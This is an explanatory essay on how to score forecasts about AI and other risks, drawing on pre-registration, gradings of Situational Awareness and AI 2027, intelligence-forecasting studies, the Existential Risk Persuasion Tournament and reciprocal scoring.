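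Registered reports have fewer positive results, but that doesn't prove the remaining ones are right, and researchers may choose the format for their riskier ideas. However, *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on 19 criteria. They rated the registered reports much higher on rigour and about the same on novelty and creativity.

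Ordinary pre-registration has a weaker record, mainly because many researchers don't keep to their plans. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* found that 10% of articles were pre-registered. These supported their hypotheses almost as often as the others did, and more than two thirds of them contained a hypothesis missing from the plan. In autism research, about 2% of papers had a pre-registration. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* checked a set of these and found that one kept fully to its plan and three disclosed every change.

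A prominent retraction shows that a statement that work was pre-registered is worth little unless readers compare the paper with its plan. About half of published findings in the social sciences hold up when other researchers repeat the study (151 of 274 claims in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*). In November 2023, *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024) reported a much higher rate for studies that used rigorous methods, including pre-registration. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation prompted by two critics, Bak-Coleman and Devezer. According to Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the journal found that the paper misstated which hypotheses the project was designed to test,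 and falsely stated that the analyses behind the claim in its title had been pre-registered.

### What carries over to scenarios

Scientists may be tempted to try several analyses and report only the one that worked. Scenario authors face a similar temptation to wait for events and then choose the reading of their forecast that fits. A fixed copy of the analysis plan or forecast, with rules written in advance for judging the result, prevents both.

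The guarantee of publication is harder to apply to AI scenarios, but when a funder or think tank publishes one, it could promise to publish a review on a fixed date, whatever the review finds. Authors whose forecasts did badly currently have little reason to revisit them.

Even with pre-registration, a scenario's author can't choose when to collect the evidence or repeat the test with new participants, as researchers running an experiment can.

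### Criteria set by the author and by a grader

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, left others to set the criteria for judging its predictions. It argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that the United States should lock down its AI labs. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026) graded eight of its predictions and rated three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge.

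Edison also lists what would change the grades. Edison marks the essay's expectation that open-source models would fade as "wrong", because the best ones were three to six months behind the leading models. The grade would return to "open" if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two model generations in a row. The prediction about AGI will be wrong if, by January 2028, no system has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering. Edison has yet to define "meaningful" and invites suggestions.

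These conditions are useful because they stop Edison from changing the standards later. According to the summary, every verdict comes with them, but the post gives them for only four of the eight predictions. They also can't undo choices Edison made after seeing two years of evidence. For example, Aschenbrenner could have meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary, which has happened. Edison acknowledges this reading but grades a broader one, because the essay's case for secrecy depends on it. That is a reasonable argument about what the essay needed, but only Aschenbrenner could have specified in 2024 what he was predicting.

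The wording of another prediction changed between the essay and the scorecard. *Retrospective Book Review* quotes the essay as predicting that by 2025/26 "these machines will outpace many college graduates". Its reviewer thinks this is plainly true of homework and exams, but that Aschenbrenner meant more. Edison words the prediction as models outpacing college graduates "across knowledge work". Edison grades it as on track, mostly from benchmark scores, but will call it wrong if models can't do most entry-level tasks without human clean-up by the end of 2026. The prediction could be judged by at least three standards, and the result could depend on which one is used.

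Even the list of predictions being graded can change. After a reader pointed out that an earlier evaluation, *How did Leopold do?*, had underemphasised the rivalry between the United States and China, the evaluators added a section on it. This improved the evaluation, but it also shows that a grader's choice of topics can affect how accurate an author looks. *AI 2027* had published dated numbers, so its team could later grade itself on those with much less argument about what the numbers had meant.

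### The costs

Edison notes that any scorecard favours an author's quantitative claims over the strategic ones that may matter more. An author who wants a good record can also choose claims that are nearly certain. Honest 95% forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.05 (lower is better), while an honest 60% forecast on a hard question has an expected score of 0.24. Outsiders could prevent this by choosing some of the questions, preferably those the threat model most depends on.

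Good questions take a lot of work to produce. McCaslin and colleagues needed 24 interviews and a team of writers, and their method for narrowing down the 75 questions worked badly for experts. A question picked at random from the bottom half of the initial ranking came second among the experts' questions for 2030, so the researchers may well have discarded better ones.

Authors may also defend a frozen claim when they should abandon it. Suppose that signpost A happens, signpost B doesn't, and an author who has spent a year publicly defending the 10% agent claim argues that the successful test was unrealistic. Under the published table the estimate should now be 28%, so readers can at least see the author avoiding the update. It would help if someone else resolved the signposts and the author could add dated revisions without deleting the original. If no escape has occurred by the deadline,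 the revised forecast scores worse than the original, 0.08 against 0.01. That looks like a penalty for updating, and it will tempt an author who fears looking foolish over a single question to keep the 10%, but the revision was still right if tests like that one really do double the odds.

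## Scoring the predictions that have already resolved

An author who pre-registers a claim also publishes the rules for judging it. Most scenarios, threat models and intelligence reports come without such rules, but parts of them resolve anyway. Anyone who then wants to score a long document has to do five things:

1. Extract the claims that events can settle.
2. Give each claim a probability, if the author didn't.
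3. Find out what happened.
4. Decide how much each claim counts.
5. Combine the results into one score.

Each step in scoring involves choices that can change the score. Even a precise claim may be impossible to settle. The foundation Open Philanthropy notes that the information needed can be secret, or that people may have stopped measuring the variable reliably by the time the forecast comes due.

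The second step is easiest when the author used words with fixed meanings. Under the American intelligence standards, "probably" means 55–80%. A forecast using that word therefore has a Brier score between 0.04 and 0.20 if the event happens, and between 0.30 and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the author wrote "could" or "we expect", readers have to judge what probability was meant. Researchers call the reader's estimate an *imputed probability*.

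### Reading probabilities into intelligence reports

Stastny and Lehner (2018) tried this with 41 reports by American intelligence analysts and drew 99 forecasting questions from them. They made 71 of the questions precise. For example, a warning of widespread fighting between two groups could become a question about whether, before a given date, a clash would kill at least 100 people within a week. The other 28 questions kept the reports' vague wording.

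Five experienced analysts then read the reports, with at most four per question. For each question, readers gave their own probability before reading the report, then gave the probability the report implied. They adjusted that figure for events since publication and then gave their own probability again. Stastny and Lehner also posted the questions on the intelligence agencies' internal prediction market, where analysts trade shares in possible events and the price serves as a probability. On average, the market's probabilities differed from the outcomes by 30 percentage points, and those the readers drew from the reports differed by 42.

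Readers often disagreed about what a report meant. Of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, 22 had readings at least 50 percentage points apart. If one trained analyst interprets a report as forecasting 20% and another as forecasting 70%, their average of 45% is not really anyone's forecast.

In the commentary *Too soon to tell…*, Mandel (2019) argues that the imputed probabilities mostly reflected the readers who assigned them. He calculated Brier scores (lower is better) from the same data.

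| Source of the probability | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Reader's own view before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What the report implied, according to the reader | 0.252 |
| The same, allowing for later events | 0.238 |
| Reader's own view after reading the report | 0.150 |

The forecasts that the readers made alone were about as accurate as the market's. The probabilities they imputed to the reports had a correlation of 0.52 with those forecasts. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also imputed more accurate probabilities to the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers. Mandel concludes that the study in effect compared the market with five analysts outside it.

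These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Two people who know a region well will often agree about what is likely there, so a reader's own view should resemble a good report's even if that view doesn't affect how they read the report. The readers also answered different sets of questions, about 75 for the most accurate and 33 for the least, and anyone with harder questions would score worse on both measures. Stastny and Lehner's check avoids the first problem by comparing readers of the same report. In 61% of cases, a reader's own probability and their reading of the report fell on the same side of the average reading. Chance would give about 50%, so readers' opinions did influence their readings, but probably not as much as Mandel suggests.

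A cleaner test would use readers who never gave their own forecast. Mandel would rather have the analysts answer the questions themselves, in numbers or in the approved words. Asking the authors is also the obvious solution for AI scenarios, since most of them are easy to reach, as long as they answer before the events.

The readers seem to have learned something from the reports even when they disagreed with them. In 37 cases a reader moved their probability away from the report's, and in 32 of these the move made them more accurate. Stastny and Lehner suggest that the analysis in a report can be useful even when its forecast is not. But the readers may also have been reacting to news from the months since the report came out.

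### 1,514 Canadian forecasts

Scorers don't have to infer probabilities when analysts state them as numbers. Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts with numerical probabilities from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes, according to *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*. Always forecasting the overall frequency of events would explain 0%, and perfect foresight would explain 100%. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on the subjects that mattered most to policymakers.

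This was much better than experts had done in Philip Tetlock's earlier research. But in *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warn against comparing the two. Tetlock's experts had often forecast five years ahead or more, whereas 59% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than six months and 96% less than a year. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate the problem with weather forecasting, which is easier in Phoenix, where the weather hardly varies, than in St Louis, where it does. Mandel and Barnes had experts rate the questions for difficulty, but only after the outcomes were known, when most things look easier to predict.

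The Canadian result is therefore good evidence that analysts can forecast the coming year well, but it provides almost no evidence about how well an AI scenario describes 2030.

Tetlock and Mellers also doubt that every error should count equally. The Brier score penalises a missed war as much as a false alarm, and they note that analysts whose only error was about World War III shouldn't expect praise. Likewise, a threat model that is right about 99 minor developments and wrong about the catastrophe would have an excellent average score.

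### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* by how fast the world was moving compared with their story, without using probabilities. A grade of 1 means a measure was on schedule, and 0.5 means it was moving half as fast. In the story, for example, the leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two and a half months after publication. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, so they graded valuation 0.44.

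| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Two versions of the predicted curve | Between the two | 0.66 or 1.04 |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion by June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
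| How much AI speeds up research on AI software | Rising from early 2025 | Less than expected | 0.17 |
| Computing power | Steep growth | Steep growth, possibly except in the largest training run | Mostly on schedule |

The task-length measure has two grades because the graph the team first published did not match its timelines model. Progress was slower than the graph showed but slightly faster than in a typical run of the model that led to the story's dates.

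The overall figure of about 65% depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged the category scores, which gives 58–66%, because they were much less sure what a given amount of computing power would achieve than how much of it companies would have. This is reasonable, and it lowered their own score, but a critic could just as reasonably argue that the speed-up of AI research, which got the worst grade, should count the most because the rest of the story depends on it.

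The pace also gives a forecast. The story reaches the start of 2027 about 1.75 years after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, reaching the same point would take 1.75 / 0.65 ≈ 2.7 years, which is late 2027. At 75%, it would take 2.3 years, which is mid-2027. The choice between these two averages therefore moves the date by about four months, much less than most disagreements about when AGI will arrive.

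In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70–90%, with about 75% as the main estimate. It isn't entirely clear how much of the rise came from faster progress, because the team also changed what it graded. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, which had missed badly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. It also split the speed-up of research into two figures, one for publicly available AI and one for AI inside companies, and left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget because it lacked data.

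The worst miss in August was the prediction of how much the public would care about AI. The survey used to measure this showed no increase. The AI Futures Project wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. That doubt is probably justified, but the team could have raised it about any measure that went against its prediction, so it was right to report the bad grade as well.

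Many of the story's predictions have no numbers, and the team graded these in words. It thought the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up very well. It considered the mid-2026 section, in which the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together, more of a miss. Some other passages were already true when the story was published. Lifland and Kokotajlo point this out about its description of how a company trains a model to follow a written specification. Counting such passages as successes would overstate how well the story predicted the future.

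### A grade that depended on a measurement

The grade of 0.17 for research speed-up is affected by a later change to the team's estimate of the starting point, so it doesn't mean that AI was improving at 17% of the expected rate. After the team wrote *AI 2027*, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. The trial led the team to lower its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start of the story. By its new estimates, the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the beginning of the year.

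An invented example shows how this affects the grade. Suppose a forecast assumed that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.10 and that this would rise by 0.01 a month, reaching 1.20 after ten months. A later study shows that the true starting point was 1.02, and the factor rises at the predicted rate to 1.12. The pace is 100% of the predicted rate if measured from the corrected starting point, but only 20% if measured from the original one, because the factor is then counted as rising by 0.02 instead of 0.10.

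The two grades lead to very different forecasts. The prediction was a factor of 1.34 after 24 months. Extrapolating a pace of 20% would move that to 120 months, but correcting the starting point would move it only to 32. The prediction was wrong about the level and deserves a bad mark for that, but a pace is a misleading way to express the error.

A post on the blog Second Thoughts misunderstood the real figure, reporting that the speed-up was only 17% of the predicted one. The blog corrected this after Lifland and Kokotajlo explained the revision in the comments. Lifland added that valuation, graded at 0.44 a few months earlier, was by then about on schedule. Valuations tend to jump when a company raises money, so that grade depended heavily on the day he calculated it.

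In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was accelerating progress by an amount that the story doesn't reach until five months later. The speed-up, which had the lowest grade of any category in February, was now ahead of schedule, though METR's estimate is very uncertain. Graders could show this uncertainty by giving each category a range, calculated from the lowest and highest plausible measurements. In February the range for the speed-up would have been too wide for anyone to quote 17% as a finding.

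### Who chooses the predictions

Other people have graded *AI 2027* and reached different results from the same events. *Checking in on AI-2027* compares the predicted 85% on SWE-bench with a score of 82% from September 2025, and calls the prediction remarkably close. It also gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 80% in August, whereas the *AI 2027* team gave it 74.5%. Companies can report several scores for one model, depending on how they run it, so a benchmark prediction should specify which score will count.

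An independent tracker follows 53 of the story's predictions. About a year after publication, it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The tracker's owner adds up the first three groups and reports that 51% of the predictions are doing well. Leaving out the emerging and untestable predictions would raise this to 27 out of 31, or 87%. Neither percentage can be compared directly with the authors' 65%, which measures speed rather than the share of claims that were correct.

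Most of the capability predictions on the longer list were running late, but several about security and government came true early. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself, about a year before a comparable AI does so in the story. A government that looked only at the average pace would have concluded that it had more time to prepare for AI hacking than it did.

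Authors who grade their own predictions know what they meant, but they can also choose the claims, weights and evidence. Lifland and Kokotajlo published their gradings in a spreadsheet, so others can recalculate the result, and in several places they chose the harsher option. An outside grader has much the same freedom, as Edison's scorecard of *Situational Awareness* showed. It would be better for outsiders to choose the claims, the authors to say how likely they had thought each one, and a third person to decide what happened.

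The choice of claims to score can even reverse the verdict on a whole field. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five that had settled by August 2026, only the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so a list of them will contain many overestimates and suggest that people expect too much from AI, whatever most forecasters believe.

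Even with a complete list, a success rate is hard to interpret without probabilities. The annual State of AI Report grades all its own predictions, which is unusual and commendable. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. This is good calibration if its writers thought each prediction had an even chance, but poor calibration if they thought each was 80% likely.

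### Underestimating AI progress

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers set the questions and collected the probabilities before the events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

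Both groups did badly on AI, and the superforecasters did worse. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
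| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On climate technology, by contrast, both groups were too optimistic. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat trend extrapolation.

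Todd found the same error in forecasts of AI progress between early 2025 and October 2026, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem of the Millennium Prize kind by the end of 2027, and OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for such a result was about 2054. Even *AI 2027*, which Todd considers one of the most accurate forecasts, underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

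Respondents to a survey about AI progress in 2025 expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. They underestimated scores on tests of computer use and hacking, and overestimated the top score on SWE-bench, where they expected 88% and the best model scored 81%. The forecasts were probably more accurate because they looked only a year ahead.

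The tournament and Todd's review cover mostly separate periods, so together they are fairly good evidence that forecasters tended to underestimate AI progress between 2022 and 2026. Current forecasters should probably shift their estimates somewhat towards faster progress. But they shouldn't assume the error will persist, because forecasters who learn about it may overcorrect.

### How many questions a score needs

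A score based on a few dozen questions says little about which of two similar forecasters is better. Suppose that each of a set of events has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. When an event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the first forecaster gains 0.07. When it doesn't, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and the first forecaster loses 0.13. The average advantage of being right is

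0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question

The advantage on a single question is either +0.07 or −0.13, which are 0.20 apart, so its standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.092. Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average advantage is 0.092 / √*n*. For 0.01 to be two standard errors, √*n* must be about 18.3, so *n* is about 340.

In the tournament, 38 questions had resolved. With that many, the worse forecaster would score better nearly a quarter of the time. Bigger differences between forecasters take fewer questions to detect. If each event has a 90% chance, about 16 questions are enough to tell a forecaster who says 90% from one who says 60%.

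These figures assume that the questions are independent, and questions about AI rarely are. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions are worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 340 questions are worth about 19. Adding more questions hardly helps, because even infinitely many would be worth only 1 / 0.05 = 20.

In the tournament, the experts gave each of the four AI results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But all four may have happened because language models improved faster than expected. In that case they are closer to a single observation, and the odds are between 2 and 4 to 1. The true odds are probably closer to that range than to 65 to 1.

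Writing and settling hundreds of good questions also takes a lot of work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to do both. The system wrote 1,499 varied questions about events in late 2025 and settled them a few months later. An expert spent about 13 minutes checking each of 100 answers and found two wrong yes-or-no answers, plus two questions that the system should have cancelled because nobody could settle them.

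Even a few wrongly resolved questions matter when the differences between forecasters are small. If 2% of questions are resolved wrongly at random, events with a 70% chance will appear to happen 69.2% of the time, and the example above will need about 480 questions instead of 340. At 5%, it will need almost 970. The system is still a great improvement for comparing forecasters who can answer any question, but it can't help much with a single AI scenario, which may contain 15 checkable numbers, about half of them on the same subject.

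### From the near future to the distant one

People score resolved predictions mainly because they hope to learn whom to trust about the rest. The tournament tested one version of this hope by comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions with their estimates of various risks of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

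This could mean that short-run skill has no bearing on long-run judgment, or that 38 questions measured the skill too poorly for a connection to appear. If true short-run skill had a correlation of 0.3 with people's estimates of long-run risk, and the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlation would be about 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 169 people. Even a strong correlation would only have shown what the better short-run forecasters believe about 2100, not that they were right.

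Long-range forecasts that have already resolved are better evidence, but very few exist. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, used experts' estimates from 1988 and 1997 of the risk that countries would acquire nuclear weapons and that national borders would change over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. In a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues say the study undercuts the common beliefs that specialists can hardly beat well-informed generalists and that accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead.

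This is encouraging because it shows that some 25-year forecasts can be useful. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately gave the forecasters a reasonable chance by asking about things that rarely change. Someone who expects no change will usually do well on such questions over any period. If 5% of countries acquire a weapon, always answering 0% gives a Brier score of 0.05, barely worse than the 0.0475 for always answering 5%. Experts on nuclear weapons could also study the countries that had already built them, whereas there are no past superintelligences to study. Comparing specialists with generalists also doesn't show whether the individuals who did best over five years did best over 25, which readers of the early *AI 2027* gradings would want to know.

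Early accuracy is most informative when rival views of the distant future also disagree about the near future. The Second Thoughts post argues that people who expect explosive AI progress and people who expect something slower and messier make similar predictions for the period before AGI arrives. If so, *AI 2027*'s success in predicting 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence for its account of what happens after that. Lifland replied that there will be plenty of evidence before AGI arrives, but that people will have to look for it carefully and may fail to update their views because none of it is conclusive.

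The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One of them, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, comes closer to the real disagreement. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts' view by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought "no" was far more likely.

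## Scoring forecasters against one another

Some of the most important questions in AI scenarios won't resolve for decades, and others never will, such as what a treaty would have achieved if governments had signed it. Researchers can still score forecasters against one another on these questions. The best-known method is *reciprocal scoring*, in which two skilled groups predict each other's answers.

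### How reciprocal scoring works

Suppose a government wants to know how likely it is that China would secretly build superintelligence by 2040 under the deal in *AI 2040*. If nobody signs the deal, no event can settle the question. An organiser could still get scored forecasts as follows:

1. Recruit people with strong forecasting records and assign them at random to two teams that can't communicate.
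2. Ask both teams the question, and tell each member to predict the other team's median answer.
3. Let the members of each team do research, share what they find and revise their answers.
4. Calculate both medians, and pay each member more the closer they came to the other team's.
5. Use the median of all the answers as the forecast.

If Team B's median is 8%, a member of Team A who answered 10% has a penalty of 0.02² = 0.0004, the square of the difference between the two. A teammate who answered 30% has a penalty of 0.22² = 0.0484. Everyone learns their score within days.

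Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). They trace the idea to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared investing to a contest in which people win by picking the faces that other entrants will pick. The worry is that entrants in such a contest have no reason to care which faces are actually beautiful.

### Why honest answers are supposed to win

Karger and colleagues respond with an example. Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is an *equilibrium*, meaning nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and expect that careful work would lead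 all three to the same number, they can win only by answering 500 million.

Superforecasters and specialists have studied the same arguments about AI risk, and their estimates still differ by a factor of ten or more, so it is doubtful that careful work leads forecasters to the same estimate.

In the mathematical version, a forecaster cares about being close to the truth, with weight α, and about being close to the other forecasters' average, with weight π, which depends on the prize. Her best answer is

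(α × her estimate of the truth + π × the average she expects from the others) / (α + π)

In the model, everyone's information is unbiased, so a forecaster's best guess about the others is the same as her best guess about the truth, and she reports it. If she thinks the others are biased, the two guesses can differ. Suppose she believes the answer is 40%, expects the others to average 20%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. She should then report (40 + 3 × 20) / 4 = 25%.

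The ground rules are meant to remove reasons like this for giving a dishonest answer.

| Temptation | Ground rule |
|---|---|
| Copy the other team's expected bias | Recruit only people with strong records, so that nobody expects a bias |
| Ignore evidence that the other team won't have | Use large teams whose members share information freely |
| Guess lazily | Choose people who value their reputations, require visible contributions to the discussion, and give prizes for the best explanations |
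| Collude with a friend on the other team | Keep the teams' membership secret, monitor the discussions, and use more than two teams |

The rule about evidence needs very large teams. If each person has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that a team of 50 misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, compared with 28% for a team of 12. Also, much of the best evidence about AI companies is private. A forecaster who had seen the examples that Anthropic withheld from its published risk report would have a financial reason to ignore them if the other team hadn't seen them.

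### The experiments

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the incentives on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and Covid-19 cases in India. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In one group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes. In another, they went to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, a random draw decided the winners. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions, with prizes for accuracy.

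The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average. More negative numbers are better. The control group's median is below its average because a few very bad forecasts raise the average.

| Group | People | Error of best estimates | Error across the whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
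| Outcome scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal and outcome scoring did equally well on people's best estimates, and both beat the control group. A second measure also counted people's estimates of how low or high each number might go. On this measure, outcome scoring did better (p = 0.03), and reciprocal scoring improved on the control group by about two thirds as much as outcome scoring did.

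But no two groups in this experiment had to predict each other's forecasts. As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out, the design was closer to *proxy scoring*, which uses a trusted estimate in place of the truth. The superforecasters on the panel were predicting real events a few weeks ahead, and they were good at it. The experiment is good evidence that a skilled panel's forecasts can substitute for outcomes on such questions, but it doesn't show that they can for questions about AI in 2045.

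A second study used two teams. In August 2020, about two dozen forecasters with strong records estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021, with and without each of 13 policies. They assumed the government introduced each policy immediately. An ordinary conditional question would have confused cause and effect, because governments are more likely to mandate masks when deaths are high. A forecaster could therefore expect more deaths under a mask mandate while believing the mandate would save lives.

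The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. They thought a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would together save more than 40,000 lives in 2020.

However, both teams could read the same published models, so we would expect some agreement even if both were wrong. The teams did much worse on total deaths. Their combined median forecast was about 280,000 for 2020 and 110,000 for 2021, but the United States reported just under 379,000 deaths in 2020 and about 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

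Later research supported the teams' low rankings for contact tracing and for bans on large gatherings, though one of the supporting studies shares an author with Karger and colleagues' paper. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues note that the studies defined the policies differently, so these comparisons are rough.

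The researchers also asked participants whether they had reported their true beliefs. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they always had. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their true beliefs by about 15% on average.

### Judging questions, explanations and policies

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) extend the method to things that have no correct answer. To judge a forecasting question, they ask a panel for the long-term risk if the answer is yes and if it is no, then calculate an *evidence ratio*, which is the gap between the panel's two average estimates divided by the typical spread among its members. If the average estimate is 12% for yes and 4% for no, with a spread of 4 points in each case, the ratio is 2. For a question about the result of a baseball final, it would be about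 zero. A high ratio means that the panel expects the answer to matter and agrees on what it would mean, though the panel may be wrong.

To judge explanations, each team reads the other's reasons and then revises its own forecasts. An explanation's score is the resulting improvement in the readers' Brier scores. If it moves a reader from 40% to 60% and the event happens, the reader's Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.16, so the explanation scores 0.20. If the event doesn't happen, it scores −0.20. Unlike judging scenarios by how much they change readers' minds, this method penalizes vivid but misleading explanations. It works only for explanations that affect forecasts of questions that will resolve.

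To judge policies, the teams estimate a risk with and without each policy, as in the Covid-19 study. Comparing the difference with the cost shows which policies are worth funding. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warn against simply choosing the policy that reduces risk most per dollar. A $1 million policy that cuts a risk by one percentage point is more efficient than a $100 million policy that cuts it by two, but a government that has $100 million and can fund only one of them should choose the second.

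They say researchers should trust any of these scores only if they reduce both random variation between estimates and systematic bias, and help to predict objective results. Two teams could pass the first test by agreeing on a wrong number, so the other two matter more. They admit that policy estimates are less reliable, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. They project that using the whole set of methods could cut a 10% risk of extinction to 5.7%, compared with 8% with ordinary expert advice, but they call these figures guesswork.

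Researchers can use games to test forecasts of a policy's effects. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can measure a decision's effect by reloading a saved game, changing that decision and playing on many times, and then score forecasts against the result. Two teams could also predict each other's answers about the same game, which would show how often they agree and are both wrong. Real governments are harder to forecast than the game, so a method that failed in the game would be hard to trust outside it.

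### Reciprocal scores and extinction

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared the participants who had the best reciprocal scores to everyone else.

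| Median chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Everyone in the group | Top fifth by reciprocal score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

The pattern was similar for extinction from any cause. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters in the top fifth put its probability at 0.4% and those in the bottom fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

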